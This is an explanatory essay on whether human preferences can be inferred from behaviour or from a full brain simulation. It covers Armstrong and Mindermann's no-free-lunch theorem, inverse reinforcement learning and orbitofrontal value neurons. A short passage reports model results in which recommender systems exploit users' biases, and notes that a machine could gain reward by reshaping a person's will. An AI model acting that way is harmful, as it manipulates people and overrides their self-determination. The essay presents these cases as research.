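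The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Suppose Occam's razor ruled out every reading except A and B. The helper who serves salad would still be either always right or always wrong, and simplicity would give him no reason to expect one over the other.

### Objections to the simplicity argument

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair and all other pairs need very long programs. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and also that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They require only that a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, have short programs, which is true in most real languages. Anyone who designs a language to favor the correct pair must already know which pair is correct.

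Another suggestion is to count running time as well as length. Reading C looks wasteful by that standard because it runs the policy once for every possible action it checks. But the pair in which Ana wants nothing runs the policy only once, so it stays among the best. One could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a new pair could follow one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

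Even so, their proof covers only particular measures of complexity. Armstrong published an informal version, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, in a series on value learning. The series editor, Rohin Shah, pointed out that the proof was specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thought it offered only suggestive evidence about the methods machine-learning researchers use to penalise complicated models.

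The argument might also seem to prove too much, since a similar one applies to physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions. One could instead treat the entire history as a single law that ignores the starting conditions, much as $p_\pi$ ignores the reward function, and the program would be only a few lines longer. Yet nobody gives up on finding the laws of nature. A possible answer is that the ordinary laws and starting conditions may themselves be the shortest description of what happens, so at worst they tie with the single law on simplicity. The reasonable pair would be more complex than its rivals if it contains verdicts about error that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann didn't prove that conjecture, and the difference from physics depends on it.

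NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published three anonymous reviews of a draft. One is very favourable. Another complains that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people, and adds that existing methods perform well even if they don't recover the true reward. Good performance is a fair defence of the methods if the goal is to imitate an expert, but it doesn't help with finding out what the expert wants.

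The third reviewer thought the regret bound added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and still thought so after reading Armstrong and Mindermann's response. The reviewer also objected that the draft assumed that the reasonable pair is complex even for someone who has the policy. The response to this objection convinced the reviewer enough to raise the paper's score. A related doubt was about how long the added lines could be. Every extra bit doubles the number of programs that could count as "among the simplest", so the phrase means little if the allowance is large. The published paper gives no figure for the allowance and requires only that it be intuitively low.

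The most natural objection, similar to the commenter's in the 2022 discussion, is that people infer one another's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer, much as Armstrong did when he appealed to a theory of mind, that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The paper calls these *normative assumptions*, which include views about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. This explains why people agree but doesn't show that what they agree on is true.

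### If the person were rational

In practice, researchers get around the theorem by assuming a planner. Economists do the same when they estimate preferences from sequences of choices, which they call dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields, which usually assume optimal choices with some randomness.

Even this strong assumption does not single out one reward function. Suppose Ana usually, but not always, eats cake when tired. Rawat and Rust show that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it will fit her behaviour perfectly, whatever she really wants. This is a version of Reading C for someone whose behaviour varies. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a reward of zero for everything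 can explain any behaviour because every choice is then equally good.

Ana has four unknown rewards, one for each food in each state, but an observer of her behaviour gets only two independent numbers, her probability of eating cake when tired and when rested. If he already knew how much she valued salad in each state, he could calculate the other two rewards. Economists often assume such values. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong value for salad will still fit her behaviour perfectly but may give wrong predictions when circumstances change.

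For a rational person, the remaining ambiguity has a precise form. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states it as a theorem: behaviour in one known environment identifies the reward function only up to a "potential", an arbitrary number $h(s)$ attached to each state. If $r$ fits the behaviour, so does

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} h(s')\, p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\beta$ is a number below 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. In effect, Ana gets a bonus for heading towards a state and a penalty that cancels it once she is there. Suppose that state is being in bed. A rational Ana would behave exactly as she would without the bonus and penalty. But if a fire alarm sent her back to the sofa every time she got up to go to bed, she would get the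 bonus without ever getting the penalty, and the reward functions with and without them would predict different behaviour.

The fire alarm also suggests how to remove the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies its rewards up to a constant, which does not affect how it ranks outcomes. Someone with a perfect simulation can run it in as many environments as they like. If Ana were rational in the required sense, knowing her whole policy could be enough to find her preferences. But Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity concerns how rational she is, and it remains in every environment, because she could want cake and deny herself in all of them.

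The assumption of rationality also has to cover what Ana believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an agent's behaviour only partly identifies its beliefs about the world, which matters when the environment changes. Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs by assuming preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players which assumed that servers wanted to win the game, and inferred from where they served how likely they thought each kind of serve was to succeed. More often, researchers assume that people know the true probabilities and infer their preferences.

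Some recent work aims to recover less than the exact reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that would lead a player to respond to others almost as the true one would, though watching a single fixed pair of strategies is sometimes not enough even for this. Rawat and Rust also cite results that sometimes all the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour agree about what the person would do in new circumstances. That may be all an economist needs to predict the effect of a tax, but a helper choosing between cake and salad for Ana needs more, because Readings A, B and C agree about everything she will do and disagree about what is good for her.

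### If researchers assume how people err

People are not rational, so researchers can build known human biases into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* did this with a bias that makes people overvalue things that are close in time. Someone with this bias may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In one test, a simulated person looking for lunch went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without the bias inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The model with the bias assigned a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café and had given in to temptation on the way there. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent also chose the café, but the margin of error was seven points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

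So assuming a particular bias can reverse the conclusion about what someone prefers, and here it moved the conclusion towards what slightly more than half of the judges thought. But much of that result came from the assumption itself. The model included people who give in to temptation and people who plan around it, but nobody who reliably avoids what they want most, so it excluded anything like Reading B before any behaviour was considered.

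A wrong assumption about bias can lead to wrong conclusions about a person's preferences. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that every practical model of how preferences lead to behaviour will be somewhat wrong, because a complete one would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. They worked out exactly which departures from the standard models still lead to correct conclusions about the reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate 2024), they found that a very small error in the model of behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, so a roughly correct psychology may not give roughly correct preferences. However, they also cite experiments in which more accurate models of behaviour led to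 smaller errors about the reward.

In some settings a weaker assumption is enough. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions on incomplete evidence, such as a doctor deciding whether to operate. The observer wants to learn how the person weighs one kind of mistake against the other. Under stated conditions, the observer can identify this weighting exactly, even if the person does not decide optimally. This is easier when the evidence is less clear, because almost every doctor makes the same decision in an obvious case, so the decision shows little about how they weigh the two mistakes.

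One could try to learn people's biases instead of writing them down. Because behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses cases in which the reward is already known to teach a system how wanting something shows up in behaviour. Children may learn partly in this way, from adults who tell them "you're not cross, you're tired". To apply this to Ana, somebody would have to supply examples of people's behaviour labelled with what they really want. Those labels would be an added assumption, and any mistakes in them would carry over to what the system infers about Ana.

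### Prediction without preferences

Predicting people takes only their behaviour, so a system can become very good at it while nobody has told it which behaviour reflects what people want. Gorman and Armstrong warn that this is dangerous, and their model of a video recommender shows the reason. The chance that a user watches a video to the end is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between the video's tricks and the ones that work on this user. The two distances play the same role in the formula. Someone who knew only the viewing behaviour could exchange the labels "preference" and "irrationality" and every prediction would stay the same. But the exchange would change the value to the user, which is $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$.

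Gorman and Armstrong modelled systems that started with different knowledge. All but one, which was designed to serve the user, tried only to get videos watched. A system that started out knowing the user's preferences chose fairly suitable videos at first, but its choices got worse for the user as it learned which tricks worked. A system that started out knowing the user's irrationalities did the most harm at first and less as it learned the preferences. The two were equally good at getting videos watched. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn what people value directly than to learn their biases and try to deduce their values from behaviour. They can't establish this for real systems with their model, because they assumed in its equations that tricks are worth nothing to users, though they suspect that being tricked is often worse than that.

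It may also be unclear whether a system that can influence people is helping them or overriding them. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong imagines an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a second button instead. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button and the outsider has overridden it, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second and the outsider has freed it from an annoying obligation. Or perhaps the outsider has changed which button it enjoys.

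Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine with a person's true reward function could get more reward on her behalf by turning her into a perfect pursuer of some goal than by leaving her alone, unless she is already fully rational. A machine in the outsider's position would make Ana incapable of choosing cake if it used Reading A, or incapable of choosing salad if it used Reading B. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination, which most people would object to losing.

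All these results concern what a person does, but a simulation of her brain also lets an observer examine how she comes to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves describe a poker player whose program might show whether she wants to win her opponent's money or flatter him by losing.

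## What knowledge of the brain's internals adds

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns policies, so it does not distinguish between two people who would behave alike in every situation, however different their brains are. But in his 2022 post about the alien, Armstrong made the stronger claim that a person's preferences and irrationality together contain more information than the complete structure of their brain.

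*Preferences and biases, the information argument* had already put the argument about policies in terms of information. A person's preferences and biases contain more information than a complete description of what the person would do, so deducing them requires information from another source.

This doesn't extend to the brain, because a brain contains more information than its policy. Running the brain's mechanism gives its policy, but many mechanisms share a policy, so nobody can infer the mechanism from the policy alone. The information missing from the policy could be in the mechanism.

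To extend the theorem, Armstrong would have to show that two ways of labelling Ana's brain both fit every fact about how it works, including what each part would do in other circumstances, yet rank the sleep and the episode in opposite orders. Such labellings are easy to find if any label can go on anything, but Armstrong would also have to show that the meaning of "preference" allows both, which is harder.

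One can also measure the gap by $K(p, R \mid M)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs the reasonable planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ given the mechanism $M$. If this program is long, even a complete scan leaves a lot to add. Comparing sizes doesn't settle whether it is long. A scan of Ana's brain would contain more information than a list of her preferences, but so would a library with no book about her. The program is short only if a simple rule derives her preferences from the scan. Disagreement between human judges is some evidence that no such rule exists. American and Indian participants who explain the same behaviour differently might well still disagree after seeing a scan, and then each verdict would contain something about the judge that isn't in Ana's brain.

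### Same behaviour, different mechanism

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process that produces it. He described a machine that keeps up a typed conversation for an hour by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the conversation so far and types the next line. The list is finite, though far too long for anyone to write. Block argued that the machine has no intelligence of its own, even though its replies are as good as an intelligent person's.

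Christiano's table is a list of this kind for Ana. If it controlled a body, the body would press play at eleven and look sorry in the morning, but most people would hesitate to say that it preferred anything. One of the degenerate pairs from the previous section, in which the planner ignores the reward function and returns the policy, accurately describes such a machine but not Ana's brain, which has no room for the list. Even if each minute could bring only one of ten situations, a list covering every possible hour would need $10^{60}$ entries, and she has fewer than $10^{12}$ neurons. Her brain must work out what to do from something more compact, and an investigator with the copy can find out how.

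In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong argues that someone who looks directly at a person's internal models can distinguish between algorithms that produce the same outputs using different models.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which the players share five cards on the table. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, so Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice could fold and give Bob the pot, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

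She may want Bob's money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she calls because she expects to win. If it instead estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* one half, she calls because she expects to lose. She calls in both cases, so only the program shows whether she wants the money or Bob.

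The example is limited as evidence about perfect simulations, because the two programs act the same in this hand but not in every hand. If Alice had worthless cards against the same confident Bob, the first program would fold and the second would call. An investigator who could run the copy in any situation would notice the difference. Armstrong concedes in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that the uncertainty "doesn't really persist" outside the single hand. In a note to the poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we could tell what a human Alice wanted by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she knew Bob's cards, but add that we make a huge number of assumptions in interpreting people this way.

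Ana always wants salad on reading A of her meals and always wants cake on reading B. These readings can be written as two programs that never differ in behaviour, but the first stores a positive number for salad and the second a negative one. Someone who can read the memory can therefore tell which program is running. They learn whether Ana wants salad only if they know that a positive number in that part of the memory stands for wanting something and not for disliking it. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same reservation about Alice. Reading her program reveals what she wants only if the names of its variables mean what they seem to mean, and the parts of a brain don't have names.

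### Erasing the labels

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong develops this problem with diagrams of his three levels of knowledge, from a closed box to a set of labelled modules. In the labelled diagram, information flows into "beliefs" and "preferences", which both feed into an "action selector" that produces the behaviour.

Inferring the brain's modules from behaviour alone requires a choice, since many mechanisms would produce the same behaviour. One can always add parts that have no effect, or suppose that angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for choosing between such explanations. Engineers who face a similar problem choose whichever model suits their purpose. Someone with a perfect simulation doesn't need to make this choice, because the simulation already includes the mechanism.

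Armstrong then erases the labels and tries to put them back. The "beliefs" and "preferences" modules have the same arrows, so swapping their labels doesn't change the diagram's shape. With the labels swapped, the circuit that registers the time on Ana's clock would be a wish, and the one that draws her towards bed would be an opinion. That sounds absurd, but the arrows don't rule it out. They also don't rule out labelling a module "tuna", or drawing the boundaries somewhere else and labelling the new pieces.

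One can rule out the tuna with the very weak assumption that beliefs and preferences take in information and influence the action selector. The new diagram then has to match the original arrow for arrow. The swapped labels still meet this requirement, and so does a worse arrangement, in which the beliefs and preferences shrink to two thin channels that only pass information along and the action selector expands to include the rest of the brain.

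This is almost the same as the planner that ignores its reward function. The size of Ana's brain ruled out only a stored-list version of that planner. The planner is possible again here because nobody has specified how large a module must be or what has to happen inside it. If the preferences module is made larger and the action selector smaller, the result is a person who wants exactly what she does, or exactly the opposite. Armstrong adds that these arrangements are simpler than a sensible one, which has to specify the boundaries between the modules.

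### What could restrict the labels

A natural reply is that people identify a belief by its *causal role*, its typical pattern of causes and effects, and not by its arrows alone. Ana's belief about the time changes when she looks at a clock, whatever time she would like it to be. An investigator with the copy can alter the clock and see which module changes in response.

Armstrong accepts much of this. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, he says that one can sometimes work out what the parts of an algorithm mean from its structure. He thinks only a few interpretations make sense if the structure is rich enough and the agent relates well to the real world.

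One of his examples is a poker program with a part that turns Bob's manner into a number. Suppose Bob is confident, the number comes out low, and the program folds. If the number is Alice's estimate of her chance of winning, she folds to save her money. But she might instead think Bob is bluffing, take his confidence as a sign of a weak hand, and fold because she wants to lose to him. The program so far is consistent with both explanations. Now suppose that each time Bob shows his cards, this part learns from them in the way an estimate of Alice's chances should. Or suppose it also takes in Alice's cards and gives a higher number when they are better. Either change would make it much more reasonable to read the number as her chance of winning.

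Armstrong's other example is harder. In the word game Codenames, one player gives a clue and a teammate has to pick the word it refers to. Bob says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin", but Alice's model of his word associations is so bad that she picks "New York", and the model gets worse every time she learns something. If the only test is whether this part of her program tracks Bob's associations, it fails. One might then relabel it as the reverse of his associations and conclude that she is losing on purpose. Armstrong thinks one could still say she is trying to win, provided this part belongs to a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him. This seems right, but it requires judging how much weight to give the surrounding structure when the part itself tracks his associations so badly.

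The causal roles of Ana's brain states make it hard to defend an interpretation that swaps her beliefs and preferences. They do less to settle what she prefers at eleven o'clock, because two states are pushing her towards different things. One makes her say she is going to bed and regret it when she doesn't, while the other makes her play the episode. She prefers the episode if a preference is whatever governs her choices, but sleep if it is whatever she stands by afterwards. The copy shows both roles in full detail, but the investigator still has to know which role makes a state a preference.

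*Learning human preferences*, by Armstrong, suggests another way to restrict the labels, which is to assume that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. An observation should then affect the preference module less, or at least more slowly. This assumption also counts against the swap, but it doesn't hold for everything people call a preference. Ana may stop wanting cake after the third slice, whereas she has believed since primary school that Paris is the capital of France. One could say that her underlying preference, for cake when she is hungry, has stayed the same, but that requires already having decided which of her states are the preferences. Armstrong presents slowness as one of many assumptions people could add, along with the idea that sudden changes in preferences accompany personal crises. He thinks somebody has to add them explicitly, because observation can reveal only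 the unlabelled mechanism.

A commenter under the same post disputed the claim that simplicity favours the bad arrangements. A version of a program that reuses the same few parts is shorter than one full of copied and pasted code, and the boundaries between its parts can be described very briefly. Treating preferences as a separate part is also useful. In ice hockey, for example, the teams change ends after the first period, and almost every movement on the ice reverses direction. A description that lists each team's goal separately from how it plays needs only a small change at that point.

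Armstrong replied that the division that makes a description shortest is probably not the one that separates preferences from everything else, and that people find it easy to separate out preferences because they have a theory of mind. He allowed that a reasoner without a theory of mind might find it easy too, and said this was worth investigating empirically. The commenter's point is a strong argument against the arrangement in which the action selector takes over the brain, since the theorem doesn't cover the shortest description of a mechanism. But it doesn't help with reversed preferences. If we reverse both what a hockey team wants and how it pursues what it wants, so that the team is trying to concede goals and failing, the description is just as modular and almost exactly as short.

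### Preferences as something onlookers compute

So far, the preferences have been some module or other. Another commenter under *Learning human preferences* questioned this. Perhaps the mechanism has features $a, b, c, d$ and so on, and

$$\text{preferences} = f(a, b, c, d, \ldots)$$

where the function $f$ is not part of the mechanism at all, and only onlookers compute it. In that case an investigator could examine every module in Ana's brain without finding one that deserved the label.

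Armstrong agreed, though he thought preferences might turn out to be a natural category once people put some effort into defining them. He writes more bluntly in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a superintelligent machine with all the world's video feeds and perfect predictions of human behaviour could still conclude that people are fully rational, and that "It would not be wrong."

But a function that onlookers compute need not be arbitrary. A car's movements determine its average speed since Tuesday once we define average speed, even though no part of the car contains that number. Similarly, the investigator can compute what Ana would choose after calm reflection by giving the copy a quiet evening to think, without finding the answer in any circuit. He still needs the rule that reflection takes priority over behaviour.

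A reader of another of Armstrong's posts thought that computer files raise the same difficulty and that nobody worries about it. Someone who simulated every particle in a computer could predict everything it did without mentioning files, just as someone who perfectly simulated a person could predict what she did without mentioning values. The reader said that replacing "values" with "files" in Armstrong's argument gives a proof that computers have no files. We can start with the rough rule that the files are whatever appears when you click on the file viewer, though we still have to define a click and say how to turn light from the screen into a file. For people, the reader suggested the rule that what someone does serves their values better than most other things they could do.

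The comparison is a good reply to anyone who concludes that preferences are unreal because finding them takes an assumption, since finding files takes one too. The suggested rule would also exclude a person who always does the opposite of what she wants. However, people who guess a file format wrongly usually get gibberish, so they know to try again. Someone who applies the wrong rule to Ana gets a sensible answer, for example that she loves cake and denies herself when she has the energy. On her evenings in front of the television, the reader's rule would favour the conclusion that she wants to watch the episode.

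### Whether a brain runs one program rather than another

Someone in the same discussion pointed out that any model, even a decision about where a box begins and ends, is in some observer's head. Hilary Putnam took a similar worry much further in *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them.

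Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A rock on a windowsill is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it. We can call its states during seven successive minutes $s_1$ to $s_7$, and define A as being in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and B as being in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$. The rock then alternates between A and B, and each state leads to the next by the laws of physics, so it seems to be running the automaton's program. The same method works for any other automaton.

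Putnam argued that any object with the same inputs and outputs as an automaton implements that automaton. If he was right, knowing the mechanism would add nothing to knowing the policy. Ana would be running both of the programs for cake and salad at once, and looking inside her head could not give us a reason to favour either.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that whether an object runs a program depends partly on what it would do in other circumstances. Putnam's definitions cover only the seven minutes that actually happened, so they don't specify what the rock would do next if it had started in a different state. Chalmers saw that requiring the right behavior in other circumstances was not enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial inside it could meet that requirement for simple automata. So he also required the program's states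 to have parts. Each variable in the program must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another according to the program's rules for every combination of values, including those that never occur. A program with a thousand two-valued variables has $2^{1000}$ combinations, and a rock is extremely unlikely to follow the rules for all of them.

This is a convincing answer about rocks, and it suits perfect simulations, which show what a brain would do in circumstances that never arise. But Chalmers accepted that one object can implement more than one program. For example, suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. The gate computes "and" if a high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if a low voltage does, and both readings hold in all circumstances. Reversing Ana's preferences along with her planner is the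 same kind of change. Both readings of her brain can be correct about all its causes and effects, so we cannot use Chalmers's conditions to choose between them.

### How many assumptions it would take

If the mechanism doesn't come with labels, someone has to add them, and the practical question is how many. In the more optimistic of two scenarios Armstrong describes, a few structural assumptions and examples are enough. A programmer might tell an algorithm that people are at least weakly rational, that they often fail to think of options they have never seen, and that a particular case of anchoring is a bias. The algorithm would generalise from these and sort the brain into plausible modules, including the preferences. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that if a machine already understands human concepts, it might be enough to point it to a collection of psychology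 research and say that the research is roughly true. A reader asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, and the reply was that it would not, but that it would probably come much closer than other approaches.

In the pessimistic scenario, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even many examples would not separate them. Armstrong points out that racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control seem quite different from anchoring and from one another. Some biases may resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. If so, an algorithm that had learned what a bias is from a few examples would probably misclassify the rest.

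He doesn't know which scenario is true. In the 2022 discussion, he thought that access to the brain would make the task easier, because someone could label one part as a pleasure centre and another as helping to retrieve information, and would probably need fewer labels than with behaviour alone. How much this would help depends on whether the brain has parts that match the labels. Ana's love of suspense may both make her enjoy the series and stop her from switching it off. If one circuit is responsible for both, it is unclear whether to label it a preference or a bias.

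## Preferences as states that can be found in the brain

Realists about preferences think the brain has parts or processes that match the labels. Some of them have described these states in enough detail for an investigator with the copy of Ana's brain to look for them, and neuroscientists have recorded from cells that seem to be good candidates.

### Desires as stored sentences

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that people think with symbols in the brain that combine much as words do in a sentence. Philosophers often picture his view with boxes. Ana believes the sentence "I will be asleep by midnight" if the symbols for it are in her belief box, and wants it to be true if they are in her desire box. A box stands for a role that symbols play and need not be a place in the brain. The symbols in Ana's desire box combine with her beliefs, such as the belief that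 she must get off the sofa to sleep, and tend to make her do whatever she thinks will make the sentence true.

An investigator would therefore look for a physical pattern that recurs in both jobs, and then work out what it is about. Fodor's test for this is, roughly, that a symbol means *cow* if cows cause it and other things cause it only because cows do. A horse on a dark night may also make Ana think "cow", but it wouldn't if cows didn't make her think it, and cows would still do so even if she never mistook a horse for one. A perfect simulation is well suited to this test because the investigator can repeatedly show the copy horses in the dark and change its wiring. He would have found Ana's desire if he found a sentence about being asleep by midnight, and deleting it without changing her beliefs stopped her from trying to get to bed.

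If Fodor's test works, the investigator can get some of the missing labels from causes and effects alone. But the test identifies desires without ranking them. He would presumably find a sentence about the next episode in Ana's desire box too, and he would need a measure of the desires' strength to tell which of the two she wants more.

Many preferences are also unlikely to have a sentence of their own in the brain. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, would rather not sleep with a scorpion in the room tonight. The cousin has probably never thought about it. Fodor could reply that the cousin's brain would work this preference out, when needed, from stored desires about health and safety. The investigator would then look for a fairly short list of basic desires and the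 process that derives the rest.

### Desires as what the brain treats as reward

People who want something usually pursue it, enjoy getting it, and learn to repeat whatever brought it about. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argued that the learning is what makes a state a desire, and that pursuit and pleasure are normal effects of desires, as fever is of flu.

On this theory, Ana wants sleep for its own sake if her brain treats sleep as a reward. This happens when her brain's representation of her getting sleep contributes to a signal that strengthens the connections that produced what she just did. In mammals, Schroeder identified this signal with the release of dopamine by certain midbrain cells. The larger the contribution, the stronger the desire, so the theory provides a measure of how strong a desire is, which Fodor's lacks.

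The investigator would first find the learning signal. He can recognise it by how it changes the connections between cells, without knowing what Ana wants. He would then trace which representations feed into it. For example, he might tell one copy that it will get a full night's sleep and another that it will get a free evening of television, then compare how much the signal jumps in each. The news has to be unexpected because dopamine cells respond mainly to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. These cells also learn to respond to cues that predict a reward, so a jump wouldn't show that Ana wants sleep for its own sake until he had ruled out that she wants it only as a means to something else.

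The theory also deals with the problem of reversed labels. A signal that strengthens behaviour differs physically from one that weakens it, so we can't swap "wants salad" for "is averse to salad" without changing the mechanism. But this only works if we accept that wanting is a matter of reward learning. We can imagine a person who pursues goals and delights in reaching them but whose brain has lost the ability to learn from the result. Schroeder's theory seems to imply that this person wants nothing, and many people would take that as a reason to reject the theory.

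### Neurons that track value

The best-known evidence about preferences in single cells comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from 931 cells there while monkeys chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. A monkey that prefers juice A will take one drop of A over one drop of B, but will switch to B if offered enough of it. In one example, a monkey was indifferent between one drop of A and 4.1 drops of B, so it valued a drop of A 4.1 times as much as a drop of B.

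Shi (2021), in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, shows how researchers calculate this figure in later experiments of the same kind. If the monkey is offered quantities $q_A$ and $q_B$, its probability of choosing B is modelled as

$$P(B) = \Phi\!\left(a_0 + a_1 \log \frac{q_B}{q_A}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are numbers fitted to the monkey's choices. The monkey is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens when $q_B/q_A = e^{-a_0/a_1}$. That ratio is the relative value of A. The number $a_1$ measures how sharply the monkey switches, so a low value means erratic choices.

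Of the 931 cells, 505 (54 per cent) responded during the task. Some fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer, some in proportion to the value of the juice the monkey chose, and some according to which juice it chose, whatever the amount. The activity of under 5 per cent depended on where the offers were on the screen or which way the monkey moved its eyes. The cells' activity seemed to reflect the juices rather than the movements needed to get them.

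The cells might be responding to something about the juice other than its value, such as sweetness or volume. In *Correction*, McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) withdrew part of their earlier suggestion that features of the reward might explain apparent value signals in several studies. They acknowledged that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had argued against this, and that the most powerful evidence came from comparing sessions. When a monkey valued one juice more highly relative to another, the cells' responses to the two juices differed by a correspondingly larger ratio. An explanation based on sweetness would have to account for why the responses follow the monkey's tastes so closely.

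The signals also change when the animal's preferences change. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* describes an experiment in which animals chose between bundles of two drinks. As they became sated with one drink, they needed more of it to make up for losing some of the other, and the orbitofrontal signals fell accordingly.

### Changing choices with an electric current

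Cells can track value without influencing what the animal chooses, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without controlling it. To test whether these cells affect choices, Shi, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues passed electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of three monkeys, in experiments first published in 2020. The cells for different juices are mixed together, so the researchers couldn't stimulate only the cells for grape juice, but they found two ways around this.

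In the first experiment, two monkeys saw the offers one after the other, and on about half of the trials the researchers applied a strong current while one of the offers was on the screen. A current during the first offer shifted choices towards the second (29 sessions), and a current during the second shifted them towards the first (25 sessions). The current seemed to interfere with how the monkey valued the offer it was looking at. A current during the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the two, also made its choices more erratic.

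The second experiment used a weaker current, meant to raise the apparent value of both juices. It relied on *range adaptation*, which means that these cells adjust their firing to the range of values on offer that day. Suppose juice A is worth between 0 and 10 units in a given session and juice B between 0 and 5, and the cells for each juice cover their range by firing at between 0 and 20 spikes a second. If $\Delta V$ is the width of a juice's range, an extra $\delta r$ spikes a second amounts to an extra value of

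$$\delta V = \frac{\delta r}{20}\,\Delta V$$

One extra spike a second then represents half a unit of A but only a quarter of a unit of B. So a current that adds the same number of spikes to both groups should shift choices towards A, the juice with the wider range.

The researchers found this tilt in both monkeys. The correlation between the difference in ranges and the shift in choices was 0.53 in one monkey (35 sessions) and 0.29 in the other (61 sessions). The difference in ranges therefore accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in the shift in the first monkey and 8 per cent in the second, so the effect is real but fairly weak. The monkeys also responded faster under the current, as they normally did when the juice they chose was worth more to them.

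There is strong evidence that orbitofrontal cells help cause choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison between two offers without changing the value of either.

It is less clear whether the current changed what the monkeys wanted. Shi describes the current as raising the subjective value of the juices, which suggests that a monkey under the current wanted juice A more. But its tastes could also have stayed the same while the current made it misjudge the offers. We can't use the recordings to decide between these descriptions unless we already agree that activity in these cells is the monkey's preference.

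Range adaptation also means that no one can read a value off a firing rate alone. In the example above, ten spikes a second stand for 5 units of A but 2.5 units of B, and they stand for other amounts on another day. Shi discusses a study in which cells for juice A switched to juice C when the researchers changed the pair of juices. An investigator with the copy could allow for this, because he can see which options it has been offered and how its cells have adapted. But he would not find one cell that permanently stores how much Ana likes sleep.

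### Using the cells to find mistakes

Economists since the nineteenth century have worried that the idea of value is circular. People supposedly choose things because they value them, but the only way to measure that value has been to look at their choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* claims that recordings from these cells "effectively break the circularity". Once researchers have found cells whose activity reliably follows the values measured from choices, they can use those cells to measure value when the choices are suspect.

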